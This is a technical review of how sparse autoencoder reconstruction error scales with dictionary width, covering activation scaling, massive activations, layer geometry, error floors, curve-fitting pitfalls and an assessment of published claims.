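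The reconstruction result is weaker than it looks. The FVU is 0.21 against 0.15, which is 40 percent more error. With a width exponent of 0.16, closing that gap would take a dictionary about eight times as wide. A cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves each direction considerable room to change during training, since its component orthogonal to the starting direction can be as large as 0.6. The interpretability scores are harder to explain away. stefanhex found a similar result with a simpler baseline, k-means clustering, which represents each activation by the nearest of a set of centres. It explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, comparable to basic SAEs though worse than the better ones.

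Ranking SAE designs by reconstruction error can also put them in the wrong order. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, recovered the true features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark despite explaining relatively little variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed the data better without learning the true features. *SAEBench* found a similar pattern on language models. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on standard proxy metrics but much better at separating concepts. That advantage grew with SAE size, but a scaling plot of FVU would show them as the weaker design.

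## How do the layer and the scaling of its activations change the curve?

Before training an SAE, a researcher chooses which layer of the subject model to study, which point within that layer to take activations from, whether to take them before or after the model normalises them, which tokens to leave out, and how to rescale the remaining activations. Two studies that train SAEs identically can still get different curves if they differ on one of these choices.

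### Layers and points within them

Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP), which both add their outputs to the residual stream. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention heads' outputs before their final linear map, on the MLP output after normalisation, and on the residual stream after the MLP. FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions most. They suggest this is because one block's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it barely changes the whole.

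On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the normalised error for the residual stream was lowest in early layers, rose through the network, and dropped near the end. Damage to the model's predictions kept growing with depth, even where the error dropped. The best learning rate also varied with the site, but by less than a factor of two. Under the sensitivity assumed earlier, a mismatch of that size would raise the error by about 1 percent, far too little to explain large differences between layers.

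A token's position in its passage also affects the reconstruction error. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction loss was close to zero at the first few tokens and then rose rapidly. In the residual stream it kept rising before levelling off. They measured error on passages of 1,024 tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues used passages of 64, which contain a larger share of early tokens that are easier to reconstruct.

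### Three scaling schemes

Activations from different layers can differ in length by orders of magnitude, so researchers rescale them in order to reuse training settings.

Gao and colleagues took most of their activations directly after layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. They then scaled every vector to length one. Anthropic instead multiplies the whole dataset by one constant, chosen to make the average vector length √d, where d is the activation dimension. This is meant to make a given sparsity penalty have the same effect on different subject models. Lieberum and colleagues also used a single constant for Gemma Scope, but chose it to make the mean squared length one.

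| Scheme | Removes each token's own average | Tokens dropped | Tokens with the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vector to length 1 (OpenAI) | Yes | None; first tokens stay in | All equal |
| Average length √d (Claude SAEs) | No | None listed in the recipe | Longest vectors |
| Mean squared length 1 (Gemma Scope) | No | Start, end and padding markers | Longest of the remaining vectors |

The weights differ because squared error grows with the square of a vector's length. If an SAE makes the same percentage error on two vectors, one ten times as long as the other, the longer one adds 100 times as much to the loss. Scaling every vector by the same constant preserves this imbalance, while scaling each vector to length one removes it and turns the squared error into a relative error per token. The GPT-4 curves are therefore close to an average of per-token ratios, while FVU on Gemma Scope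 is a ratio of averages. As the previous section showed, these two measures can have different exponents even for the same SAEs.

### The per-token mean and the dataset mean

"Subtracting the mean" can refer to two operations. Layer normalisation averages the d entries of one token's activation vector and subtracts that single number from each entry. The other operation subtracts the dataset mean μ, a vector that is the average activation over all tokens.

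The activations (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), for example, both have a per-token mean of 2. Subtracting it gives (3, −1, −2) and (3, −2, −1), which still share a large first entry. Subtracting the dataset mean, (5, 0.5, 0.5), gives (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which leaves only the differences between the two. The outlier ratio γ, which compares the length of the mean activation with the spread around it, falls from 7.1 to 5.2 when the per-token mean is subtracted and to zero when the dataset mean is subtracted.

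Only the second operation prevents the dead latents that a large mean causes. Simon and colleagues list Gao and colleagues among earlier users of mean-centering. Gao and colleagues initialized their SAEs' learned offset to the geometric median of the data, which fits that description, but the subtraction they applied to each input vector does not.

### Massive activations

A few tokens have vectors far longer than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced this to a few very large entries in those vectors. An entry counts as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive entries appeared abruptly at layer 2, always in the same two dimensions, and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

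They also barely depend on the text. Across 100 passages, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive entries to zero, the model's predictions collapsed, but replacing the entries with their average values made almost no difference. They conclude that these entries act as fixed biases, which attract attention from other tokens.

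Massive activations occur most often at the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 99.65 percent of the tokens in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary produce them when placed first. A first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every passage. Gao and colleagues found that first-token vectors in GPT-2 small were more than ten times as long as others, except at the earliest and last layers. In passages of 64 tokens, a first-token vector ten times as long as the rest would account for 61 percent of the total squared length. Scaling every vector to length one would reduce its share to 1.6 percent.

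Dropping the first token does not always remove all the massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also carries them, and in some other models, so do words such as "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (2024) shows that in Mistral-7B, the start marker carries them if the text begins with one, and otherwise the first full stop does. A filter based on vector length would catch both cases.

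Training and testing must also use the same filter. Gemma Scope SAEs were trained without start markers, so including them in a test measures performance on vectors the SAEs could not have learned. The comparison in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* excludes start markers and padding.

### How a few long vectors change the slope

Suppose one vector in a thousand has length 100 and the rest have length 1. At the narrowest width, the SAE's squared error is 30 percent of the squared length on ordinary vectors and 3 percent on long ones. As width grows, the error falls as n^(−0.10) on ordinary vectors and as n^(−0.30) on long ones. The table shows how much each group adds to the raw error.

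| | Narrowest | 8 times as wide | 64 times as wide | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 0.300 | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.10 |
| Long vectors | 0.300 | 0.161 | 0.086 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.600 | 0.404 | 0.284 | 0.18 |

The total error has an exponent of 0.18, although 99.9 percent of the vectors follow an exponent of 0.10. The slope falls from 0.19 over the first half of the range to 0.17 over the second, and someone fitting the curve could mistake this slight bend for a floor. FVU would have the same slope. Dropping the long vectors or scaling every vector to length one brings the exponent back to 0.10.

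The bias can also go the other way. If the error on the long vectors stayed at 3 percent at every width, these vectors would add a floor of 0.30 unrelated to ordinary text. The total would then fall only from 0.600 to 0.498, giving an effective exponent of 0.045.

Long vectors also change the effect of a sparsity penalty. In this example, fixing the mean squared length shrinks ordinary vectors to 0.30 times the target length, while fixing the average length leaves them at 0.91 times. Their squared errors are nine times smaller in the first case, so the same L0 penalty is nine times as large relative to them. Dropping the start markers first, as Lieberum and colleagues did, avoids much of this effect.

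As with the dominant directions in the previous section, the bias is probably small for well-trained TopK SAEs, because one latent can reconstruct most of a long vector. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the three most frequently active latents always included one for the first position. A large bias is more likely if the SAEs are narrow or undertrained, or if their training data excluded the long vectors.

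Removing the outlier dimensions that Simon and colleagues linked to dead latents requires subtracting the dataset mean. Scaling activations to length one does not remove them, because they are large at every token.

### Scaling across 68 layers

Most scaling laws for SAEs were fitted at a single layer, so they cannot show how much the exponent depends on the layer. Zaher and colleagues tested this with 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from the residual stream at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At each layer, they fitted Gao and colleagues' law without its floor and calculated the effective exponent at 50 active latents per token.

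The exponent started high at the input, fell to a low in the middle layers, peaked about five-sixths of the way through the model, and fell again at the end. Among the three layers of the 2B model with reported figures, it ranged from 0.23 down to 0.12. Halving the error takes a dictionary about 20 times as wide when the exponent is 0.23 and about 320 times as wide when it is 0.12.

They then asked whether the shape of the activations could predict these differences. They treated the activations at each layer as points on a surface, or manifold, and measured four properties from 50,000 vectors per layer:

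- Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. The estimate comes from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.
- Multi-scale curvature measures how much worse a flat surface fits a point's 200 nearest neighbours than its 30 nearest.
- Tangent variation measures how much the best flat fit rotates from one point to the next.
- Heterogeneity measures how much intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

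Multi-scale curvature was the best single predictor. It accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the exponent across layers of the 2B model and 93 percent in the 9B model, and layers with higher curvature had lower exponents. A regression fitted to the 2B layers, using curvature alone, also predicted the 9B exponents with an R² of 0.92. (An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.)

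### Geometry against depth

Geometry changes smoothly with depth, so any other property that changes with depth might predict the exponent just as well. To check this, Zaher and colleagues divided each network into four blocks of consecutive layers and predicted the exponents in each block from the other blocks. They also left out the layers next to the block being predicted, since neighbouring layers are very similar.

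| Predictor | 2B, fitted layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, fitted layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Flexible curve in depth (cubic spline) | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

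The values are R², and a negative value means the predictions were worse than predicting the average every time. Depth fitted the known layers extremely well but failed on the held-out blocks. Geometry still predicted the exponent well on those blocks, so it is the better predictor for a layer where nobody has trained SAEs.

This is weaker evidence that geometry causes the differences. When the held-out block is at either end of the network, a function of depth must extrapolate beyond the layers it was fitted to, which polynomials do badly. The geometric predictors have an advantage because they use measurements from the held-out layers themselves. Other measured properties, such as the outlier ratio, would have the same advantage, but geometry was compared only with functions of depth. Zaher and colleagues also found that geometry could not predict the small variation that remained after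 they fitted the flexible curve in depth.

### Synthetic surfaces

In Gemma, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces across which the two varied independently. The surfaces had 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions and sat in a 128-dimensional space, and 13 of them were exactly flat. On each surface, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096.

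They analysed the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, because 32 latents are enough to capture the curvature of simpler ones. Intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in the exponent, and curvature alone explained 9 percent. For the error at the largest width, curvature explained 51 percent and intrinsic dimension 23 percent. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

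The proposed explanation is that any fixed set of k latents can reach only a flat region of at most k dimensions. A curved surface bends out of this region, leaving an error that grows with the curvature. Zaher and colleagues call this a geometric wall. It cannot be a strict limit, because a dictionary with a latent for every point on the surface would have no error. They conclude, more cautiously, that extra width reduces the error only slowly over the widths they can train.

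The experiment shows that each property can affect scaling when the other is held fixed. It is less clear whether their effects are equally strong in Gemma, where the intrinsic dimension at the six layers with the most SAE widths was about 15 to 26, mostly above the range of the synthetic surfaces.

### Do the Gemma exponents measure the layers?

Most layers have SAEs at only the two widths common to every layer of their model, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B model. Two widths are enough to estimate a slope but not to separate the exponent from a floor, as Zaher and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted floors at six layers that have SAEs at three or more widths. At the three of these layers in the 2B model, the exponent fitted with a floor was almost constant, at 0.38 to 0.40, while the effective exponent varied from 0.12 to 0.23. The layers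 may therefore differ mainly in their floors. Noise in the slopes is a smaller concern, since measuring the error on a different text collection typically changed the exponent by less than 0.005.

The training of the SAEs is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lieberum and colleagues trained the wider SAE in each pair on twice as many tokens as the narrower one, but under the GPT-4 convergence trend it would need 2.5 times as many in the 2B model and 3.9 times as many in the 9B model. Zaher and colleagues argue that this affects the size of the exponents but not how well geometry predicts them. That holds only if undertraining is similar at every layer, and Gao and colleagues found that the early layers of GPT-2 small needed more tokens. Layers with complicated geometry might also take longer to learn, which would create a correlation between geometry and the exponent.

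Undertraining could explain the full drop in a 2B exponent from 0.23 to 0.12 only if it were severe enough to raise the wider SAE's error by about 16 percent relative to the narrower one's. But at layers 0 and 1 of the 9B model, the wider SAE had a higher error than the narrower one at 50 active latents, which suggests training problems. For the fits with floors, Zaher and colleagues removed points where error rose with width or the slope looked implausible, which left 193 of 212. Most of the removed points were at the two largest widths. This cleaning makes the data agree better with the fitted law and may hide training problems.

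The error measure also makes the floors hard to compare across layers. Zaher and colleagues divided each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, without subtracting the dataset mean. On this measure, two layers that both have a floor of 0.20 in FVU would have floors of roughly 0.16 and 0.04 if their outlier ratios were 0.5 and 2. Within each model, the fitted floors followed the same order as curvature and intrinsic dimension, but differences in the mean activation could have affected the order of the floors.

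Their checks do not settle this. They excluded the 5 percent of tokens with the highest relative errors and the 5 percent with the lowest, which limits the influence of extreme vectors. They also repeated the analysis with the angle between each activation and its reconstruction, but a large shared mean makes that angle small too. They subtracted the dataset mean when measuring geometry, and doing the same for the error would be a simple test. The exponents are more reliable than the floors, because each token's error is divided by the same number at every width.

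### Moving an exponent to another site

Researchers should check an exponent measured at one site before applying it to another. Even within one model and one family of SAEs, the effective exponent varied by nearly a factor of two between layers. In April 2024, Anthropic similarly warned that the details of its own sweep, at one layer of a four-layer model, would probably vary with the model and the layer.

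Exponents from two models can also appear to match because only one fit subtracts a floor. Zaher and colleagues note that their exponents five-sixths of the way through Gemma come within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that the GPT-4 law gives at the same relative depth. However, only the GPT-4 fit subtracts a floor. Without subtracting it, the GPT-4 law gives an effective exponent of 0.10 over the same widths, compared with about 0.15 for Gemma. Subtracting floors for both models widens the gap, with exponents of 0.18 for GPT-4 and 0.38 to 0.40 at the three 2B layers.

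Geometry could help a researcher choose which layers to test, at least within the Gemma 2 family. When planning a large run, it is safer to train SAEs of several widths at the target site, with the same token filter and activation scaling as the final run.

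## How many parameters can the measured points support?

Every scaling-curve formula has parameters, numbers that a researcher adjusts to fit the measured errors. A straight line on a log-log plot has two, a power law with a floor has three, and Gao and colleagues' joint law for width and sparsity has six. Each extra parameter lets the formula fit the points more closely, but the points may contain too little information to determine the parameter's value, so an excellent fit can have a nearly arbitrary exponent.

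### From a straight line to a surface

To fit a straight line, a researcher takes the logarithm of each width (x) and each error (y) and finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points. Its slope is

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Reversing the sign of the slope gives the effective exponent. Two widths determine the line, and a third shows whether the points lie on one.

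No such formula gives the best values for a power law with a floor, A·n^(−α) + F. One reliable method is to try a range of values for F, find the A and α that best fit the points for each one, and record the remaining misfit. The curve can fit three widths exactly if they show flattening, so testing the formula requires at least a fourth.

In the joint surface, A, α and F depend on the sparsity k. Each needs two parameters, one for its level and one for its change with log k, for a total of six.

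| Formula | Parameters | Fewest points that determine it | Extra points that test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in logs | 2 | 2 widths | A third width |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 3 widths | A fourth width |
| Joint surface without a floor | 4 | 2 widths at each of 2 sparsities | A third width and a third sparsity |
| Joint surface with a floor | 6 | 3 widths at each of 2 sparsities | A fourth width and a third sparsity |

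Measuring more sparsities is a poor substitute for measuring a third width. With two widths, the floor could be estimated only from slight curvature in the relation between log error and log k, which is why Zaher and colleagues fitted no floor at most Gemma layers.

These are minimum counts for perfect data. With real data, the spread of the widths matters more than their number.

### A slope that depends on the range

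Leaving out an error floor that exists makes the fitted exponent too small. In Gao and colleagues' joint law at k = 32, the width exponent is 0.163, but the local slope calculated earlier is only 0.094 at 32,768 latents. At 1,048,576 latents, the slope falls to 0.072 because only 0.157 of the total error of 0.356, or 44 percent, is reducible.

The slope of a straight line fitted over a range of widths is roughly the average of the local slopes in that range. The next table applies the same law to three ranges, each spanning a factor of 32. The last range goes beyond the width of any SAE that Gao and colleagues trained.

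| Widths measured | Exponent from a straight line |
|---|---|
| 2,048 to 65,536 | 0.101 |
| 32,768 to 1,048,576 | 0.083 |
| 1,048,576 to 33,554,432 | 0.061 |

Two groups could therefore study the same activations with equally good SAEs and report exponents that differ by 40 percent, only because one group trained wider dictionaries.

A straight line can fit the points well even when the error includes a large floor. With six widths from 2,048 to 65,536, the line has an R² of 0.999 and misses no point by more than 0.5 percent, although the floor makes up 32 to 45 percent of the error.

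Zaher and colleagues give an exact formula for the loss of slope between two widths, n₁ and n₂, with reducible errors R₁ and R₂:

effective exponent = α − log[(1 + F/R₂)/(1 + F/R₁)] / log(n₂/n₁)

Between 32,768 and 1,048,576 latents, F/R rises from 0.72 to 1.27. The resulting correction of 0.080 lowers the exponent from 0.163 to 0.083. At the three Gemma 2 2B layers with fitted floors, the correction ranges from 0.15 to 0.28. The floor's share of the error is one minus the ratio of the effective exponent to the fitted one. That share is about 40 percent at one layer, where the effective exponent is 0.23 and the fitted one is 0.38, and about 70 percent at another, where they are 0.12 and 0.40. These corrections are as large as many published exponents, and they are only as reliable as the fitted floors.

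### How the exponent and the floor trade off

Over a short range, a curve with a low floor and a small exponent looks much like one with a high floor and a large exponent. The table below shows fits to noise-free errors computed from the joint law at six widths from 2,048 to 65,536, with k = 32. For each assumed floor, it gives the best-fitting exponent and the fitted curve's predictions for wider SAEs. The true floor is 0.199.

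| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest miss at the six widths | Predicted error at 1 million latents | Predicted error at 16.8 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.335 | 0.253 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.3% | 0.343 | 0.272 |
| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.349 | 0.284 |
| 0.199 | 0.16 | 0% | 0.356 | 0.299 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.3% | 0.365 | 0.317 |

The fitted exponent nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while every curve stays within 0.5 percent of the points. The choice of curve matters for planning because reaching an error of 0.30 requires about 3 million latents under the first curve and about 80 million under the last.

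Suppose each measured error carries independent random noise of 1 percent. With these six widths and a free floor, the standard error is about 0.07 for the exponent and 0.14 for the floor, so neither estimate is much use. Knowing the floor would reduce the exponent's standard error to 0.006. With the floor still free, extending the series to ten widths, up to 1,048,576, cuts the standard errors to about 0.02 for the exponent and 0.03 for the floor. Adding four widths inside the original range instead would cut the six-width standard errors by only about 14 percent.

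The same problem affects language-model scaling laws. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) made synthetic data for such a law and found two fits whose misfit was within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the training range, they differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. For four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for fits at least as good as the standard procedure's. Across these fits, the compute needed to reach a target loss varied by a factor of 14 to 146, partly because the standard procedure had not found the best fit.

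Their remedy is to report the range of predictions from all near-optimal fits. Their algorithm divides the parameter space into boxes, calculates the lowest misfit that any point in each box could have, and discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit. For an SAE curve at one sparsity, the scan over floors gives nearly the same information, because it shows how the misfit and the predictions change with the floor.

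Even when the exponent is uncertain, a comparison of two exponents may be reliable. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared image-and-text models with and without a separate image encoder. On the multimodal task, each curve had six points over a tenfold range of compute. They fitted one shared floor to both curves, then repeated the fit with floors from 0.05 to 1.45 times that value. The model without an encoder had the larger exponent every time, even though the exponent for the model with an encoder changed from 0.30 at the fitted floor to 0.14 at the lowest one.

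SAE researchers could run the same test on two designs, but the result depends on assuming that both have the same floor. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that both of their models predict the same data. But two SAE designs may level off at different errors on the same activations, for example if one shrinks its latents' values. Fitting separate floors makes the exponents ambiguous again. In the table above, identical points give an exponent of 0.10 with no floor and 0.19 with a floor of 0.25, so two identical curves could seem to scale very differently. A ranking of the designs is much better supported if it holds with both shared and separate floors.

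### Weighting the errors and finding the best fit

A fit also depends on how the researcher measures the gap between curve and points. Minimising squared gaps in the raw error gives narrow SAEs more weight, because their errors are larger. Under the joint law at k = 32, a 1 percent miss at 2,048 latents counts about three times as much as a 1 percent miss at 1,048,576. Using log error instead gives the two misses equal weight. Log error is the better choice if the noise is a constant percentage of the error, and raw error is better if the noise has a constant absolute size. Repeated runs at one narrow and one wide width would show which description of the noise is more accurate.

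A common shortcut is to subtract a trial floor from every error and fit an unweighted straight line to the logarithms of the remainders. This gives the wide SAEs too much weight. At 1,048,576 latents, the floor makes up more than half of the error, so a 1 percent error in the measurement becomes a 2.3 percent error in the remainder. A better method uses the subtraction only for a first guess, then minimises the differences between the fitted and measured total errors.

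Many language-model studies limit the influence of outliers by using the Huber loss on log errors, which squares small gaps and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe the usual threshold between the two as 0.001, or about 0.1 percent. If SAE errors have 1 percent noise, nearly every gap exceeds that threshold, so the fit behaves like one that minimises absolute gaps. With six widths and three parameters, the curve then tends to pass almost exactly through three of the points, and changing one point can make the fit jump. A threshold close to the measured noise would avoid this.

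The software may also stop before it reaches the best fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a law from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) that predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, using one power-law term for each and a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the gaps over the data points instead of summing them, which made the value being minimised so small that the optimiser stopped early. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to 240 of the points, the floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the exponent for training tokens rose from 0.28 to 0.37. The recommended amount of training fell from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which agreed with the original paper's other two methods.

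The early stop also made the original result look very precise. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated uncertainty by refitting resampled data, but the optimiser barely moved from its starting values each time. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the interval from their own fit was roughly 50 times as wide. An SAE researcher can catch this failure by starting the optimiser from several distant points, tightening its stopping rule, and checking that the results agree.

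Rounding can cause similar errors. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the token exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the token term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The joint law for SAEs is less sensitive to rounding. Rounding its two width coefficients leaves the exponent at k = 32 uncertain by about 0.002, which changes the reducible error at 16.8 million latents by about 4 percent.

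### Noise, shared errors and dropped points

Repeated runs end at slightly different errors because the random initial weights and the order of the training data vary. Training with several seeds at the narrowest and widest widths measures this noise directly. Without repeats, the researcher has to estimate it from the gaps between the points and the fitted curve, which also include any error in the formula.

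Researchers usually use the bootstrap to estimate a confidence interval for the exponent. In its simplest form, they resample the measured points with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this thousands of times. Besiroglu and colleagues did this with their 240 points. The method works less well with six widths, because about a third of the resampled datasets leave out the widest SAE.

Chen and colleagues used a version better suited to short series. They kept all six compute budgets, shuffled the gaps between the points and the fitted curve, added these to the fitted values, and refitted. This version needs a correction too, because a three-parameter curve fitted to six points absorbs some of the noise. The remaining gaps are typically about 30 percent too small, so the intervals are too narrow.

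Points in a joint fit are often less independent than they look. Zaher and colleagues interpolated the errors at each width onto nine sparsities. Five widths would then give 45 points, but if one width was trained with a poor learning rate, all nine of its points are likely to be too high. Treating all 45 as independent would make the exponent look far more certain than it is. Resampling whole widths, or refitting with one width left out at a time, gives a more realistic range for the exponent. Errors shared by every width do less harm. If all the SAEs are tested on the same unusually difficult text, the curve mostly moves up and its slope changes little.

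None of these methods detects a smooth bias. A fixed learning rate or a shared token budget can produce a false floor that matches the points to within a fraction of a percent, as earlier sections showed. Resampling those points would give a narrow interval around the wrong exponent.

Dropping points that lie off the trend is sometimes reasonable, but the reason should come from outside the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their main estimates five models that had unusually high losses and the fewest training tokens for their size, less than 0.4 per parameter. The original law still fitted poorly when they included these models in their tests. An SAE researcher could exclude runs that failed a convergence criterion chosen in advance and report the exponent with and without them.

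Using the formula to choose which points to fit is circular. One of Zaher and colleagues' filters removed points where the local exponent was implausible or rose with width. In a power law with a floor, the local exponent can only fall with width, so this filter removes evidence against the floor before the fit. It dropped only 10 points, but the filters mostly affected the two largest widths, which carry the most information about the floor. Zaher and colleagues then compared the law with three other formulas using the Akaike information criterion, a score that balances misfit against the number of parameters. The law with a floor scored best at five of six layers, and the filtering probably helped it.

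### Predicting wider SAEs

The most direct test of a formula is to fit it to the narrower SAEs and predict the error of wider ones. R² on the fitted points is a poor guide to how accurate those predictions will be. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas for language-model loss on several sets of runs. On one set, two fits both had an R² of 0.995, but one had three times the other's error on far extrapolation. In another comparison, the fit with the higher R², 0.996 against 0.995, had nearly four times the extrapolation error.

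The held-out SAE must be much wider than the fitted ones for the test to be informative. In the six-width example, the straight line's prediction is 1.4 percent too low at twice the largest fitted width and 5.9 percent too low at 16 times that width. With 1 percent noise, only the second error clearly stands out from the noise. Even at 16 times the width, assuming a floor of 0.15 instead of 0.199 lowers the prediction by only 1.9 percent. Detecting that a curve is flattening therefore requires a much smaller held-out width than estimating where it will level off.

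A successful prediction also supports the formula only as far out as it was tested. On their multimodal task, Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to results from the four smallest compute budgets and predicted the loss at 2.5 times the largest of those, with errors of 0.01 and 2.2 percent for the two kinds of model. Their main forecast, the compute at which the model without an encoder catches up with the other, is about six times their largest budget. Refitting with one budget left out at a time gave forecasts from 4.3 × 10^21 to 9.8 × 10^21 operations.

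The held-out SAE needs to be trained as carefully as the others. If it is undertrained, its error will be too high, and a correct formula will seem to fail. For this reason, Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE can't test their convergence law. The researcher should also fix the formula before looking at the held-out error. Someone who tries five formulas and keeps the one that predicts best has used the held-out point for fitting, and needs to test the formula on another width.

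### Disagreements that start before the fit

Two scaling laws can disagree even if both fits are sound. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that training data should grow more slowly than model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at about the same rate. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, describes how Porian and colleagues traced this disagreement in 2024. They found that it came mainly from the warm-up and decay of the learning rate, other training settings, and which parameters each group counted in the model's size, and they reproduced both results by changing these choices. Groups studying SAEs make similar choices, such as whether to change the learning rate with width and whether to count dead latents in the width. If two groups' exponents differ for such reasons, fitting either group's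 points better will not reconcile them.

A recommendation can be more stable than the parameters behind it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' conclusions under various changes and found that their advice on how to divide compute was robust. An SAE researcher may likewise be able to choose a sensible width within the measured range without knowing the floor.

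Other researchers can check any of this only if they have the measurements. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described the curve fitting and 17 released scores or model checkpoints. Most of the papers that gave the number of points used fewer than 50. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the Chinchilla data from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They could still refit the law because they had 240 points. For an SAE with an error of 0.45, an imprecision of 0.01 is about 2 percent of the error, which is too coarse to determine an error floor from six widths.

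## Which published scaling claims survive these controls?

The table below checks seven published claims against the six controls. "Met" means the researchers applied the control across the widths they compared, and "partly" means they applied it in a weaker form or to only some of the runs. "Unmet" means their published methods show they did not apply it, and "unreported" means the paper gives too little information to tell. An unmet control leaves a claim untested in that respect but is not evidence against it. Only the text-embedding claim conflicts with some of its own data.

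| Claim | Learning rate | Convergence | Dead latents | Error and sparsity | Site | Fit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error falls predictably with width at fixed k | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Holds, but the exponent and floor are local |
| The fall is steeper at larger k | Partly | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Well supported on GPT-4 |
| Text-embedding exponents run from 0.12 to 0.18, rising with k | Partly | Unreported | Met | Partly | Partly | Unmet | Range holds locally, rise with k holds on one of two datasets |
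| TopK scales more steeply than ReLU | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Unreported | Plausible, no independent test |
| Larger subject models need wider SAEs and have worse exponents | Unreported | Partly | Unreported | Partly | Partly | Unreported | Holds at fixed k, cause unknown |
| Switch SAEs match TopK with a tenth of the compute | Partly | Unmet | Unreported | Met | Partly | Partly | Some saving is likely, its size is uncertain |
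| Cross-layer transcoders follow FVU ∝ m^(−0.16) | Unmet | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Unmet | A local slope, not comparable with SAE exponents |

### Error falls predictably with width

Gao and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence. They scaled the learning rate with width, trained to convergence, fixed k and kept nearly all latents alive. However, their joint law describes only one layer of GPT-4, and they give no error bars for its six coefficients. Anthropic's 2024 sweep also found smooth trends, but it used the same learning rate for every width.

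There appears to be no published study of an open model that tunes the learning rate at each width, trains every SAE to convergence, tracks dead latents and repeats all this at several sites. The closest is the work of Koriagin and colleagues, who varied width, training length and the amount of unique data together on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. Their SAEs had 32 active latents on average. The best explained variance at each width gives these effective exponents:

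| Training tokens | FVU at 16,000 latents | FVU at 128,000 latents | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.327 | 0.05 |
| 640 million | 0.348 | 0.289 | 0.09 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.10 |

Over the same widths and with k = 32, the GPT-4 law gives an exponent of 0.09. It is encouraging that two different models give similar exponents, but the Llama exponent may still be rising with more training. The last doubling of the training budget lowered the widest SAE's error by 3 percent and the narrowest SAE's by only 0.2 percent. Another 3 percent drop in the widest SAE's error would raise the exponent to about 0.12. Each point is also a single run, and all the runs use the same learning rate.

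The two groups agree far less about the fitted parameters. Koriagin and colleagues' law for Llama has a width exponent of 0.49 and an FVU floor of 0.24, while the GPT-4 law has an exponent of 0.163 and a floor of 0.199. Given unlimited data, going from 128,000 to 16.8 million latents would cut the error by about 10 percent under the Llama law and by 29 percent under the GPT-4 law.

The fitted error floor for Llama is probably too high. At the largest budget, the fitted law implies an effective exponent of 0.08, but the measured errors give 0.10. In the short runs, wide SAEs are further from convergence than narrow ones, which the formula can't represent directly because its width and data terms are separate. The width term can absorb some of that difference, making extra width look less useful than it is.

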